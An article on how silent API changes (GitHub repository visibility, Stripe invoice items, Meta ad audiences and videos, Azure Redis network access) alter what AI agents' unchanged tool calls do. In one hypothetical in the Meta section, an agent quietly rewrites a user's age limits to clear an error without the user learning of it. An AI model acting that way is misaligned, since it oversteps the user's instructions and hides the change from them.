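# Silent changes to API defaults and field meanings, and what they do to the actions of AI agents

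## How an API call gets its consequences

An application programming interface (API) is the set of requests that a program accepts from other programs, together with the rules for writing them. Other software can use a calendar service's API to create, move and delete meetings, or a payment company's API to charge cards. A silent change to an API alters what an existing request does while the request stays valid. Software can send the same request and get the same confirmation as before, but the request may now also email forty guests or let a stranger open a file.

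Such changes matter especially for AI agents, programs built around a language model that carry out tasks by sending requests to outside services. In an ordinary program, a developer writes the request once and tests it, but an agent composes each request as it runs, using a short description of the service and often with no developer watching.

Each such request is a tool call, which consists of a tool name and a set of arguments. A tool has named fields (also called parameters), and an argument is the value the caller gives for one of them. The schema is the published description of each field's name, its type and whether the caller must fill it. The handler is the code that receives the call and carries it out, and the effect is what then happens in the world, such as an email arriving in someone's inbox or a record being deleted. Because the schema that callers read is separate from the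 handler that the service runs, a developer can rewrite the handler without changing the schema.

### From a sentence to a tool call

Many agents find and call their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic released in 2024 (*Introducing the Model Context Protocol*). The Agentic AI Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation, has hosted it since December 2025. *Two Years of MCP Builders* (Soria Parra and Delimarsky, 2026) reports more than 700 million downloads of MCP's software kits in the 30 days to 23 November 2026, up from about 90 million in November 2025. Downloads are only a loose measure of use, because automated build systems fetch the same package repeatedly, but tool calls have also risen. *MCP Usage Surged as the Protocol Went Stateless* (Agentic AI Foundation, 2026) reports that tool calls from ChatGPT users in August were 98 times their January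 level. The current revision of the protocol dates from 28 July 2026, and the next is planned for 30 March 2027 (Delimarsky and Soria Parra, 2026, *A More Predictable Release Cycle for MCP*).

The host, which is the application that runs the model, requests a list of tools from the server. The server returns a name, a description and an input schema for each tool. The host passes these to the model, which picks a tool and writes its name and some arguments. The host then sends the call to the server, where a handler executes it. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the specification's page on tool calls, gives the example of a weather tool whose only input field is a required location. The sample call contains only "New York", and the sample reply gives the temperature as 72°F. The schema has no field for units, so Fahrenheit must have been set by the handler or a service it calls.

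In *When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning*, a study from the Korean research university KAIST, Kim and Kang (2026) point out that an ordinary MCP call includes the tool's name and arguments but doesn't identify the handler or the schema the model was reading when it wrote the arguments.

### Who fills in the blanks

Suppose a user types "move this meeting to 3 pm" and the agent has an invented tool, `move_event`, with two required fields and several optional ones. The model writes:

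```
move_event
{ "event_id": "ev_42", "start": "15:00" }
```

The call doesn't specify the time zone, whether a weekly meeting moves once or permanently, or whether the guests are notified. Something has to determine each of these before the meeting can move.

The model is the first layer that can set the call's values. It has already turned "this meeting" into an identifier and "3 pm" into a clock time. It could also have written a value for the guests but did not, so that decision is left to the layers below it.

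Next, the agent framework, which is the software around the model, sends the call. The Model Context Protocol's base specification, *Overview* (2026), requires every request to carry metadata that the model didn't write, including the protocol version and the client's capabilities. The login credentials, which determine whose calendar the call can access, also come from outside the arguments. Some software also writes values into empty fields, such as a small library from Lumenize that fills in declared defaults before it checks the data.

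The tool server then translates the call into the calendar service's format, and a third party's design decision can determine whether participants are notified for all downstream users. Nylas sells developers a single calendar interface that works with several providers. According to Nylas' *Understanding `notify_participants` in the Calendar and Events API*, the interface's one yes-or-no field becomes "notify all" or "notify none" at Google, while Microsoft's service accepts only "yes" and rejects "no" with an error. If a user's report on GitHub is right, Microsoft's connector to Google Calendar kept the notification setting at "none" with no way for the user to change it, and people newly added to a meeting got no notice.

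To reach Google, the tool server will probably use a client library, a package that turns a line of code into a web request. Google's *Calendar API . events*, the reference for its Python library, shows `sendUpdates=None` in the method for deleting an event. `None` means "no value" in Python, so the service's default applies unless the code sets a value.

The remote service therefore fills in many of the values that a call leaves blank. In Google's *Events*, the reference page for the method that modifies an existing event, the field `sendUpdates` accepts "all", "externalOnly" (only guests who do not use Google Calendar) and "none", but no default is listed. The older field it replaces, `sendNotifications`, defaults to "false", with a warning that some emails might be sent anyway.

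Finally, account settings can affect what a call does. If a call specifies "15:00" without a time zone, the service may take the zone from the user's profile, so the time can differ between a user in Berlin and one in Boston. An organisation's administrator may also have restricted invitations to outsiders. These settings don't appear in the call, so two users who send identical arguments can get different results.

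### The formula and the three kinds of change

All of this fits in one line. Let *a* stand for the arguments the caller wrote, *d* for the defaults, *c* for the account and session context, and *h* for the handler. Then

**effect = *h*(*a* completed by *d*, *c*)**

"Completed by" means that each field *f* the handler reads has the value *a*(*f*) if the caller wrote one and *d*(*f*) otherwise. Kim and Kang arrive at the same rule when they simplify the source code of a GitHub tool. The field `private` takes the caller's argument if there is one and the default otherwise, and its value determines whether a new repository (a project's store of code) is private or public.

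Where several layers can supply a value, each one fills only what the layers above it left empty, so *d*(*f*) is the value from the first layer that has one. A connector that always sends "none" to Google therefore protects its users from any later change in Google's default for that field, but not from a decision by the connector's developers to send a different value. *h* covers all the code between the call and its effect, including Nylas's translation step. A value that the service looks up in the user's profile belongs to *c*.

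Now let an agent send the same call twice, before and after some change at the service. Its arguments are identical, so *a* is fixed, and any difference in effect must come from *d*, *h* or *c*. The defaults can differ in two ways: a field that was already there gets a new value, or a field that did not exist before joins the list. Changes to *h* or *c* can alter the effect even when every value in the completed call stays the same. That makes three kinds of change, which the invented meeting call can illustrate:

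| What changes | At the service | Effect of the same call |
|---|---|---|
| An existing default in *d* | Omitted `notify_guests` goes from "no" to "yes" | The meeting moves and forty people get an email |
| A new field enters *d* | `rebook_room` arrives, with "yes" as its default | The meeting moves and the company pays for a second room |
| *h* or *c*, with *a* and *d* as before | The handler starts to apply `start` to the whole series | Every future meeting moves |

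Real services provide examples of each. The GitHub tool's default for `private` switched from public to private between two versions. Google's release notes for 2026 describe a new calendar feature, custom event labels, that works only if the caller sets a new field, `eventLabelVersion`, to 1. In October 2018, Google (2018) announced that guests who do not use Google Calendar would from then on always get an email when someone created, changed or deleted an event. The organiser could still choose "Don't send", but that choice now applied only to guests who used Google Calendar. The context can also change a call's result, just as the handler can. Kim and Kang recorded a task-list call with no arguments that, after a reconnection, returned a task from a different session.

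The border between the second and third kinds needs some care. A new field always brings new code with it, since the handler has to read it, so strictly speaking *h* changes as well. What sets the second kind apart is that the caller could get the old effect back by writing the right value into the new field. The formula also gives a test for when a new field is harmless. Its default must be neutral, in the sense that

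*h*<sub>new</sub>(*a* completed by *d* and the new default, *c*) = *h*<sub>old</sub>(*a* completed by *d*, *c*)

for every call that was valid before. Google's label field appears to pass, because a caller that omits it leaves the feature off. The invented `rebook_room` fails.

The three kinds of change also differ in what a caller can do about them. A caller can guard against a changed default by setting the value explicitly. In Kim and Kang's runs, an explicit `private: true` kept the repository private under both versions of the tool. A caller can do the same for a new field only after someone learns that the field exists. If the handler interprets an old value differently, there may be no value the caller can send to get the old effect.

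### What "default" means in a schema

A reader might expect to find *d* in the tool's schema. MCP tools describe their fields in JSON Schema, a widely used notation for the shape of data, which has a keyword called `default`. If a tool's author writes `"default": false` next to `notify_guests`, readers would naturally assume that a call without the field will behave as if the field were set to `false`.

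The `default` keyword does not itself fill in a missing value. The validation specification of JSON Schema (2022), which defines the dialect that MCP uses, lists `default` as an annotation, alongside `title` and `description`. The keyword "can be used to supply" a value, and nobody is required to apply it. The value can be anything, though the specification recommends that it fit the field's own type. JSON Schema's *Annotations*, the project's plain-language guide, states that validation does not fill in missing values from `default`. It adds that schema authors typically use the keyword to express that a missing value means the same as the default, but this convention does not oblige the handler to treat it that way.

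A newer draft from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets many of the internet's technical standards, explains why the keyword is so weak. An annotation attaches to data that exists, and an omitted field doesn't exist. IETF's *JSON Schema* (2026) therefore describes the annotation as useful for little beyond checking whether a supplied value matches the default, and notes that it mostly serves programs that generate documentation or web forms. The same limit applies to ordinary web APIs, which often use the OpenAPI format. In that format, a schema's default "documents the receiver's behavior rather than inserting the value into the data", according to OpenAPI Initiative's *OpenAPI Specification v3.2.0*.

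The Model Context Protocol (MCP) does not require anyone to fill in a missing value from a schema's `default`. Its July 2026 revision widened tool schemas to allow any keyword in JSON Schema's 2020-12 dialect, including `default`. Servers must validate all tool inputs, but validation ignores `default`, and the protocol's rules on JSON Schema deal with dialects, references and resource limits. Test data in the MCP code for the Go programming language includes a case titled "the default keyword does not do anything if the property is missing".

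So a parameter has two defaults, one published in the schema and one applied by the running code, and only the second belongs in the formula. A simple mistake can make them differ. A developer might change one line of the handler so that a missing `notify_guests` counts as "yes" but forget to update the schema, where the default is still "no", and every call would still validate. A developer could just as easily correct the schema and leave the handler alone, and a reviewer comparing the old and new schemas would then report a change in behavior that never happened.

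The caller's software can determine which of the two defaults applies. If a framework like Lumenize copies the published "no" into the call, the handler receives an explicit value and its own "yes" is never used. A framework that leaves the field empty gets "yes". The same model, with the same tool and the same written arguments, then sends forty emails from one application and none from another. Developers run into this problem in practice. In *Validate Payload node doesn't implement default values?*, Dolf_Andringa asked the makers of one automation platform why a declared default never appeared in the data. They answered that their software treats the keyword as an annotation, while other software handles it differently.

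### What counts as silent

Here, a change is silent if the service still accepts the old call and returns success. Both conditions are observable. In the current Model Context Protocol specification, a successful reply has the result type "complete" and an error flag set to false. A failure is either a protocol error, for an unknown tool or a malformed request, or an execution error, for a value out of range or a broken business rule. Clients should pass execution errors to the model so it can correct the call and retry.

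If the calendar service makes a loud change, such as renaming `start` to `start_time` and requiring the new field, the next call fails. The model receives the reason and corrects the call, so the only effect is a delay in moving the meeting. After a silent change, the meeting moves and the reply reports success, so the agent goes on to its next task with no error to correct.

A change that is silent in this sense can still leave a visible trace. A successful reply might read "Event moved, 40 guests notified", and a model might detect the change from that text, but only after the emails had gone out. Silent changes are also not necessarily harmful, since GitHub's new default was more cautious than the old one.

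A silent change can also be publicly announced. Google published its 2018 change on a company blog, and a developer who read the post could prepare for it. But changelogs are published for people to read, separately from the API calls. Under the Model Context Protocol (MCP), servers should send a notification when their list of tools changes, but it goes only to clients that have subscribed to it, and new code behind an unchanged list doesn't call for one. The version number in each request identifies the revision of the protocol, not the release of the tool. A server may add its own name and version to a reply, but the MCP specification describes these as unverified and intended for display, logging and debugging, and advises against using them to change what a client does.

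## Defaults that change under an omitted argument

A new default for an existing field affects only callers who omit that field, and agents are likely to be among them. If a user asks for "a repository called project-x", a model that fills in only what the user mentioned will send the name and leave the other fields to the service's defaults.

### A repository with only a name

GitHub's MCP server lets agents create repositories, add files and review code. Its `create_repository` tool requires only a name. In version 1.3.0, a call with only a name created a public repository, which anyone on the internet can read. In version 1.4.0, released on 17 June 2026, the same call creates a private one. GitHub (2026) documents the new default in the server's README, where the entry for `private` now ends "Defaults to true (private) when omitted."

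The old default usually caused harm one step later, when the agent uploaded files to the new repository. A new repository holds little or nothing, so making it public exposes almost nothing. The agent then uploads the project with another tool, `push_files`, which has fields for the repository, branch, files and message, but none for visibility. That call makes the source code public, along with any passwords left in it.

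According to the overview attached to the code change, GitHub wanted to reduce the risk of "unintentionally creating public repos in agent-driven workflows". The developers changed the handler, schema, tests and documentation together, so the published default matches the running one. They also fixed the field's description. GitHub's record of the edit shows that it previously read only "Whether repo should be private", so a model could not tell from the description what would happen if it left the field out.

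Kim and Kang sent the same call, giving only the repository's name, to unmodified copies of both releases. A local program stood in for GitHub's web service and recorded what each server passed on. Version 1.3.0 requested a public repository and version 1.4.0 requested a private one. No real repository was created, so the test does not cover account rules that GitHub would apply to the request. An organisation that forbids its members to create public repositories would presumably have blocked the first request. Kim and Kang also examined the source code of eight other releases, of which four defaulted to public and four to private.

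Users got the new default at different times. People who connect to the copy of the server that GitHub hosts got it when GitHub deployed the change. Those who run the server on their own machines keep the old default until someone installs a newer release. GitHub's example configuration for Docker, a common tool for running packaged software, doesn't specify which release of the server to use. Docker normally reuses a copy it has already downloaded, so a developer who used this configuration in May 2026 and never downloaded a newer copy could still be creating public repositories by default in December.

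GitHub had made a similar change to its website six years earlier. *Default visibility for new repositories* (2020) announced that the web form would preselect "Private" for people who had signed in through their organisation's single sign-on, to keep sensitive company data from accidentally reaching public repositories. People using the form see the selected option before they create the repository, whereas someone who asks an agent to create one may never see that there was a choice.

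### An invoice without its pending charges

The payments company Stripe lets a business record a charge, called a pending invoice item, when the work happens and bill the customer for it later. Before API version 2022-08-01, a request to create an invoice added the customer's pending items automatically. From that version on, if the request omits the field `pending_invoice_items_behavior`, it defaults to `exclude` and the invoice leaves those items out, according to Stripe's *Removes the include_and_require value when creating invoices*.

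A plumber's agent might record a $150 call-out fee on Tuesday and create the customer's invoice on Friday, giving only the customer's identifier. The old version would include the fee on the invoice, while the new one would leave it off and still pending. The call succeeds in both versions.

Stripe made the change to give businesses more control and flexibility over pending items. Under the old default, an agent that meant to bill for one job might also bill for an unrelated pending charge. The new default protects the customer from this but moves the risk to the business, which may never collect its money. Stripe's change is less clearly a move towards safety than GitHub's, because whether it is safer depends on whose loss one counts.

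The same release also removed one of the field's accepted values, `include_and_require`. Setting that value explicitly did not preserve the old behaviour, but the call should return an error after the upgrade, so the developer can decide what the invoice ought to contain. If the developer had left the field empty, the call succeeds and produces a smaller invoice with no error to reveal the change.

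Stripe tied the change to a version, so it reached only businesses that moved to 2022-08-01 or later. Stripe tells developers to check their current version, upgrade their client library or the version named in their requests, and test the integration. A business that upgrades its account can return to its previous version within 72 hours. That is long enough to notice a failed call, but a business that invoices on the first of the month and upgrades on the fifth will create its first short invoices more than three weeks after that window closes.

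Old code can also cause this problem in new agents. Many Stripe examples predate August 2022 and didn't need to set the field, because the default already did what the developer wanted. A language model that learned from those examples may omit the field when it writes a call for a current version. The pending charges then stay off the invoice, even though the business has not upgraded anything.

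### Wider audiences for new ads

Meta's Marketing API lets software buy advertising on Facebook and Instagram. An advertiser describes the intended audience in an ad set, a group of ads with shared settings. The Advantage+ audience option lets Meta's delivery system look for people beyond that description. Meta's document *Advantage+ audience* lists the limits that still apply when the option is on: location, minimum age, language and any lists of people the advertiser has excluded.

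The field `advantage_audience` switches the option on with 1 and off with 0. Before version 23.0 of the API, which Meta released on 29 May 2025, callers could leave it out of any ad set. Mahon (2025), in *Marketing API*, explains that from version 23.0 the result of leaving it out depends on the other limits in the call:

| Limits the caller sets on a new ad set | Result if `advantage_audience` is missing |
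|---|---|
| Default age and gender, with no interests or customer lists | The option is on |
| Narrower limits, with permission for Meta to relax them | The option is on |
| Narrower limits, without that permission | The call fails until the caller writes 1 or 0 |

This design is more careful than a single new default would have been. In the first row, the caller has asked for all adults in the United States, so there is little audience left to add. In the second, the caller has already allowed Meta to go beyond the stated limits. In the third, where a silent switch would most clearly contradict what the caller wrote, Meta returns an error. Its example of a failing call is an ad set for people aged 30 to 50 on a particular customer list.

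An agent can still resolve that error badly, because either 1 or 0 satisfies the requirement. If it picks 1, which turns the option on, Meta fixes the maximum age at 65 and accepts a minimum only between 18 and 25, so the upper limit of 50 can't stay. The agent would have to rewrite the age limits to get the call accepted, and the user might not learn that an error had prompted the change.

The new default can change who sees an advertiser's ads, though it doesn't raise the budget. Mahon justifies it by saying that Advantage+ audience has improved performance across several advertising objectives compared with the usual approach, but the announcement gives no figures. An average improvement would also do little to help an advertiser who needs a narrow audience for reasons other than cost, such as a clinic recruiting patients for a study.

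The new default applies only to new ad sets, so an agent that edits last year's ad set leaves its audience setting unchanged, while an agent that creates a matching ad set may turn the option on.

Callers could also delay the change by staying on version 22.0, which was available until 19 February 2026 according to Meta's *Version 22.0* (2025). That gave developers almost nine months to read about the new default and test it. But if an agent reaches Meta through a tool server, the server's developer picks the version, and the model receives only the server's own schema. If the developer moves from 22.0 to 23.0 without updating that schema, a change that Meta tied to a version becomes a silent one for every agent that uses the server.

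### Videos in catalogue ads

Three months later Meta changed another advertising default without giving callers that choice. Its catalogue ads use products and pictures from a list that the advertiser maintains, which may also contain product videos. The field `media_type_automation` determines whether those videos can appear in the ads. Callers who omitted it used to get ads without these videos, according to Vettasseri's announcement in *Marketing API* (2025). Under the new default, `OPT_IN`, the videos can appear unless the caller specifies `OPT_OUT`.

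The post is dated 25 August 2025 and the change began on 1 September, which left developers a week to update their code. Meta then introduced it gradually and planned for it to apply everywhere by 20 October. The change affected newly created ads in three formats: single image, carousel (a row of cards that the viewer swipes through) and collection (a main picture or video above a set of products).

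A video might have been in the catalogue for months, perhaps uploaded by another team for the company's online shop. An agent that creates a carousel with the same arguments as before can now show that video to the public. Vettasseri advised advertisers to add videos to a catalogue only when the videos were ready for immediate use in ads. Following this advice means changing how people manage the catalogue, and those people may not know that an agent is creating ads from it.

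Vettasseri gave two reasons for the change. It would improve results by making better use of advertisers' videos, and it would make the API match Ads Manager, Meta's website for advertisers, where the setting was already on by default. But as with GitHub's web form, a person using Ads Manager can see the setting and turn it off, whereas software that omits the field doesn't show anyone that there is a choice.

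The change seems to have reached every version of the API. Vettasseri's announcement covers all such ads made through the Marketing API after the launch date and mentions no version. Jain (2025), in *Introducing Graph API v24.0 and Marketing API v24.0*, repeats that wording but marks other items "Applies to v24.0+". The dates are stronger evidence. Version 24.0 came out on 8 October, more than five weeks after the rollout began, so the first affected calls must have used older versions.

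Jain also lists the new default among the major changes in the version 24 release of Meta's client libraries, which could suggest that it belongs to that version. But Meta's official changelog, *Version 24.0* (2025), has no entry for it, and neither does *2025 Out-of-cycle changes*, Meta's list of changes made between versions. The new default most likely applied to every version then in service, although Meta never said so explicitly. If so, a developer who stayed on version 22.0 to keep the old audience default would still have been subject to the new video default.

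The setting was still on by default in May 2026, when Meta last updated *Allow product video in Advantage+ catalog ads*. `OPT_OUT` still turns it off, and a developer who specified that value before September 2025 would have avoided the change.

### Identical calls on the same day

For seven weeks, the old and new video defaults were both in use. In a staged rollout, a provider turns a change on for a small share of its traffic, watches for problems, and increases the share until the change reaches everyone. Providers often use the account number to determine which calls get the change, so that each customer gets consistent results. They can also update the servers one after another, in which case the result depends on which server receives the call.

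Meta did not explain which method it used. If it sorted by account, an agency running the same agent for two clients could send identical calls on 20 September and get videos in one client's ads but not in the other's. If it updated server by server, one client could get both results in a single afternoon. Either way, the default *d* in the formula is no longer the same for everybody. It depends on the context *c*, through a fact about the account or the server that the caller can't see.

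This also undermines testing. Suppose the change has reached a fifth of accounts, chosen at random, and a developer checks it with five test accounts. The chance that all five still have the old default is 0.8<sup>5</sup>, or about 33 percent. In that case the developer would conclude that nothing had changed, which is wrong for a fifth of accounts. An account that still has the old default can also lose it later without any action by its owner. Passing `OPT_OUT` explicitly avoids the problem, because the result no longer depends on which group the account is in.

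### When callers rely on the safer default

GitHub's change is probably an improvement for users who always have the newest release, but it also changes what a sensible caller does. Under version 1.3.0, a developer who wanted a private repository had to write `private: true`, and that call creates a private repository under either release. The documentation for version 1.4.0 lists private as the default, so a model that reads it can reasonably omit the argument. The repository will then be private only if the server that receives the call runs version 1.4.0 or later.

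Software operators often go back to earlier releases, and often for reasons unrelated to the feature in question. If version 1.4.0 had a bug in its search tool, an operator might reinstall 1.3.0 and unintentionally restore the public default for new repositories. When Kim and Kang replaced the newer servers with older ones while name-only calls were waiting, every waiting call became a request for a public repository.

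Returning to an old default can be worse than never having changed it. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 100 calls come from users who want private repositories. Under the old documentation, where the default is public, 80 calls include `private: true` and 20 omit it, so 20 repositories become public by mistake. Under the new documentation, where the default is private, only 30 calls include it because the other 70 can rely on the default, and no repository becomes public. If the old server then returns, those 70 calls create public repositories, 50 more than before the default changed. This continues until the models read the old schema again or someone notices.

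The change can still be a good one, since rollbacks are usually short and a default may last for years. But callers who care about the outcome should keep writing the value even after the provider no longer requires it.

### Whether to change a bad default

Supporters of safe defaults can point out that some mistakes are much harder to undo than others. An owner who makes a repository private by mistake can make it public in a moment, but making a public repository private does not recover the copies that strangers have already downloaded.

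A little arithmetic shows how far this argument goes. Among calls that leave `private` out, let *q* be the share in which the user wanted a public repository. Let *E* be the average loss when a repository is exposed by mistake, and *H* the loss when one is hidden by mistake. The public default costs (1 − *q*)*E* per call on average, and the private default costs *qH*. The private default is therefore better when

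**(1 − *q*)*E* > *qH*, or equivalently *q* < *E* / (*E* + *H*)**

If wrongly exposing work does 100 times as much harm as wrongly hiding it, the threshold is 100/101, so private is the better default unless more than 99 percent of the callers who omit the field want their work to be public.

Those who would leave defaults alone can reasonably reply that *q* depends on the default's history. If a service has created public repositories for years, most developers who wanted private ones have learned to ask for them. The calls that still omit the field come disproportionately from people who are happy with the result, and some of them have built other things on it, such as a website that reads its files from each new public repository. Changing the default breaks working programs to protect callers who mostly set the field already. The provider also can't tell deliberate omissions from careless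 ones, since both produce the same request.

This reply is stronger for ordinary programs than for agents. A developer tests a program and finds out what omitting the field does, but an agent writes a new call for each user and may leave out `private` because nobody mentioned it. Until version 1.4.0, GitHub's schema did not document that omitting the field made the repository public, so a model that relied on the schema could not have left it out to request a public repository. The share *q* is probably well below 99 percent for such calls, and GitHub was right to change the default.

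Other fields have no default value that is safe for everyone. If a calendar service notifies guests by default, an agent that reschedules someone's meetings may send forty unwanted emails. If the service doesn't notify them, forty people may turn up at the old time. Even a default that preserves data can do harm. Suppose a customer-records service used to delete a person's uploaded documents along with the account and now keeps them unless the caller asks for their removal. The change prevents accidental loss, but a company that promised to erase a former customer's data would still hold the documents, even though its logs would show that the request succeeded.

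A provider can limit the disruption from a change by leaving old versions unchanged, as Stripe did with invoices and Meta with audiences. It can also remove the default and make the field required. Existing programs that omit the field then fail until someone edits them, which is a serious problem for a service with many long-running integrations. The change is less disruptive for agents, because a model that receives the current schema can see the requirement before it writes the call. If GitHub had made `private` a required field, the model would have had to choose a value for project-x or ask the user for one.

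## New fields that act on callers who do not know them

API developers usually treat a new optional field as harmless, but whether it is depends on the kind of compatibility they mean. Kim and Kang note that Google's API guidelines and its Protocol Buffers data format distinguish wire, source and semantic compatibility. A change is wire-compatible if the new server can still read an old message, source-compatible if old programs still build against the new client library, and semantically compatible if an old message still does what it used to do. A new optional field is almost always wire- and source-compatible, because a message without it is still well formed. Whether it is semantically compatible depends on what the handler does when the field is missing.

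Before a new field is added, the handler's code already fixes the behavior that the field will control. The field's default is neutral if it keeps that behavior, as the default for Google's event-label field appears to, and active if it changes it, as the default for the invented `rebook_room` field does. An active default gives every existing caller's requests a new effect, even when the caller's developers have never heard of the field.

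### Two additions that seem to leave old calls alone

A Stripe subscription consists of items, such as a basic plan and five extra seats. Deleting an item used to take effect immediately, even if it produced an invoice that the customer had not yet paid. Stripe's *Adds payment behavior control for subscription item deletion* describes an alternative that arrived with API version 2026-02-25. If the caller sets `payment_behavior` to `pending_if_incomplete` and the deletion would generate an invoice that requires payment, Stripe holds the deletion as a pending update. Stripe ties the new behaviour to that value, so a call without the field, such as one from an agent built in 2025, should still delete the item at once.

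A neutral default also preserves any problems in the old behaviour. Stripe added the field partly to stop items from disappearing before payment was confirmed, and this can still happen to callers who don't know about the field.

Meta's budget-sharing field is probably neutral too, though there is less evidence for this. On 18 August 2025, Meta announced that callers creating an advertising campaign could set `is_adset_budget_sharing` to True, which lets ad sets share up to 20 percent of their budget with others in the same campaign. If one ad set has $100 a day for Berlin and another has $50 for Hamburg, up to $20 of Berlin's money could go to Hamburg, which could then spend $70. The total would still be $150, but Hamburg's spending could exceed the $50 limit the advertiser had set for that audience.

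Meta's entry describes True as the way to enable sharing, which implies that sharing stays off if the caller omits the field. But the entry gives no default, so an advertiser who needs fixed budgets is safer setting the field to False than omitting it.

The field applied to version 21.0 of the API and all later versions, so Meta added it to versions already in use. As with the video default, staying on an older version did not protect callers. If this default had been active, it could have changed how existing callers' campaigns spent money.

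### A cache that closed to the internet

Microsoft's Azure MCP Server lets agents manage resources in Azure, the company's cloud. One of its tools creates a Redis cache, which keeps data in memory so that applications can read it quickly. An earlier version of the tool's documentation listed fields for the cache's name, size, location, access keys and add-on modules, but none for network access. In release 2.0.0-beta.31, the tool's handler always sent Azure `publicNetworkAccess: Enabled`, the setting for a cache that accepts connections from the internet.

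The next release, beta.32, added the field `public-network-access` with a default of `false`, so the same call now requests a cache that is closed to the internet. A default of `true` would have left the call's behavior unchanged, but Microsoft chose the one that reduces exposure, as GitHub did with new repositories.

Kim and Kang compared the two releases using 30 resource names, each in a call that omitted the field. Beta.32 requested a closed cache every time, and beta.31 requested an open one. Local software recorded the requests, so the test created no real caches. The 30 pairs show that the result is repeatable, but not how many callers omit the field in practice. Kim and Kang also analysed the source code of eight other releases and found that four lacked the option and four used it.

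Both defaults can hurt a caller. A stranger who can reach an open cache normally still needs to log in, so open network access removes a barrier but does not by itself leak data. But nothing visibly goes wrong, and the cache may stay open for years. A closed cache causes trouble sooner. If an agent creates one for a website hosted with another company, the creation call succeeds but the website can't connect. Its developer may spend an afternoon checking passwords before suspecting a field added within the past week.

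That developer may not have chosen to upgrade, either. According to Microsoft's *CHANGELOG* (2025), the server updated itself by default with each new release, and releases came out twice a week in August 2025. If Microsoft kept that arrangement for the 2.0 betas, many callers received the new default without doing anything.

Microsoft's newer documentation gives no default for "Public network access". It lists the field as optional and describes it as "Whether public network access is allowed". GitHub fixed the same kind of omission in version 1.4.0. The entry for access keys in Microsoft's table does give a default, which is false.

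### What omission does in Azure Managed Redis

The tool sends its requests to Azure Managed Redis, which had recently gained the same setting. According to Microsoft's guide to private endpoints, the service originally allowed two network arrangements. A cache without a private endpoint, which is a connection from inside the customer's own network, was open to the internet. Adding a private endpoint closed public access automatically.

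API version 2025-07-01 separated public access from private endpoints. Wang (2025), in *Introducing the PublicNetworkAccess property to Azure Managed Redis*, explains that a cache can now have public access, a private endpoint, both or neither. This suits companies where one team creates the cache and another manages the network, because the first team can create a closed cache before the second sets up an endpoint. Wang calls the addition a "security-related breaking change".

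Microsoft's template reference for the new version marks the property as required, with "Enabled" and "Disabled" as the only values, so a request without it should fail. Callers on older versions could still omit it, and the caches they created have no value for it. In reply to Lee (2025), in *Unable to update API version for Microsoft.Cache/redisEnterprise resource type*, a Microsoft moderator explained that the API version belongs to each request and that Azure doesn't store it on the cache. An old script could therefore keep omitting the property until Microsoft withdrew the old versions, which it scheduled for 31 October 2026. After that, the script should get an error.

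This is a cautious way to add a dangerous field, but it protects only callers who reach the service directly. A tool server that uses the new version has to send one value or the other, and its developers can make that choice for the agent. Beta.31 always sent "Enabled", and beta.32 sends "Disabled" unless the agent asks for something else.

Microsoft's command-line program for managing Azure was due to follow the service. Release 2.92.0, scheduled for November 2026, was to make `--public-network-access` a required argument for creating these caches and change the default for access keys, a form of login, from enabled to disabled. A script that omits both arguments would fail because of the first change, and its developer may then discover the second. A script that sets only the network argument would get the new access-key default with no error.

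A similar product has yet another rule. In Azure Cache for Redis, the property with the same name is optional and its default is "Enabled", according to Microsoft's *Redis* reference page. A request to create a cache with no network setting can therefore have any of these results:

| Where the caller omits the setting | Result |
|---|---|
| Azure Cache for Redis | Public access is on |
| Azure Managed Redis, API versions before 2025-07-01 | Public access is on unless the cache has a private endpoint |
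| Azure Managed Redis, API version 2025-07-01 or later | The request is invalid |
| Azure MCP Server, beta.31 | The server requests public access |
| Azure MCP Server, beta.32 | The server requests no public access |

A model that learned the rule for one of these could easily apply it to another.

The new property also changes what a later step does. Under the old rule, an agent could close a cache to the internet by adding a private endpoint. If the agent now creates the cache with the property set to "Enabled" and adds the endpoint, public access presumably stays on, because the service supports both. An agent following instructions written for the old service would then leave the cache open while appearing to secure it.

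An agent also can't fully undo an experiment with the setting. Wang warns that once someone sets the property on an older cache, it can't return to having no value. Switching from "Enabled" to "Disabled" still works, but the endpoint no longer determines the matter for that cache.

### Explicit values that the server ignores

Writing `private: true` protects a repository under both GitHub releases because both handlers read the field. Setting a value explicitly may not work when the field is new. Kim and Kang's analysis classified explicit values of the Azure network option as "UNKNOWN" for the older releases, whose handlers never used the option and had "Enabled" written into their code. If beta.31 accepted a call with `public-network-access: false`, it would still request an open cache. It might instead reject the unfamiliar field, which would be safer. Kim and Kang's classification is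 based on the source code and doesn't show which would happen.

Many servers ignore fields they don't recognise so that newer clients can work with older servers. A company with thousands of customers can't upgrade every client and server at once, and if older servers rejected unknown fields, requests that used a new field would fail. Validation doesn't necessarily catch unrecognised fields, since JSON Schema permits undeclared fields unless the schema's author forbids them.

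The formula from the first section shows what this does to a caller's precautions. Let *F* be the set of fields that the handler reads, and let *a*<sub>*F*</sub> be the part of the written arguments that belongs to those fields. Then

**effect = *h*(*a*<sub>*F*</sub> completed by *d*, *c*)**

Adding a field outside *F* to the call leaves *a*<sub>*F*</sub> unchanged, so the effect is unchanged too. The caller gets the same result whether it sets the field to "yes", sets it to "no" or leaves it out.

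The harm done when an older server ignores a field depends on what the field is for. Some fields add something extra, such as a coloured label on a meeting, and little is lost if the label is missing. Others prevent something, such as notifying guests, publishing a file or allowing access from the internet. If the server ignores one of these, the caller gets the effect that the field was supposed to prevent. The worst case is a field such as `dry_run`, which is meant to make the server report what a deletion would do without deleting anything. A server that accepts the call but doesn't support the field deletes the records.

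If the API ignores a field set to `false`, the log can be more misleading than if the caller had omitted the field. A log with `public-network-access: false` and a success message looks like proof that the cache is closed to the public network, whereas a reader who sees no such field can at least wonder what the default was.

Agents can make the same mistake with a current server by using the wrong name. The Azure tool calls its option `public-network-access`, while the service behind it calls the property `publicNetworkAccess`. A model familiar with the service's documentation might use the second name when calling the tool. If the server ignored it, the tool would apply its own default, and a request for public access would produce a cache closed to public access.

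A service can also start ignoring a field that it used to honour. In March 2025 Meta announced that, from 10 June, its advertising reports would ignore `use_unified_attribution_setting` and `action_report_time`, two parameters that affect how the reports credit results to ads. The reports would use Ads Manager's settings whatever values callers sent, so that the figures in both places matched. The change affects only the reported figures, but an agent that moves money towards the ads with the best figures could spend differently because of it.

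### Ignored fields that start to work

A server that ignores unknown fields may later give one of them a meaning, which changes what existing calls do. Suppose the developer of a scheduling agent adds `priority: 1` to every calendar call for the company's own records. The calendar service has no such field and ignores it. A year later, the service introduces a `priority` field, in which 1 means that the new meeting may displace others at the same time. The agent sends the same call as before, but its meetings now displace colleagues' meetings.

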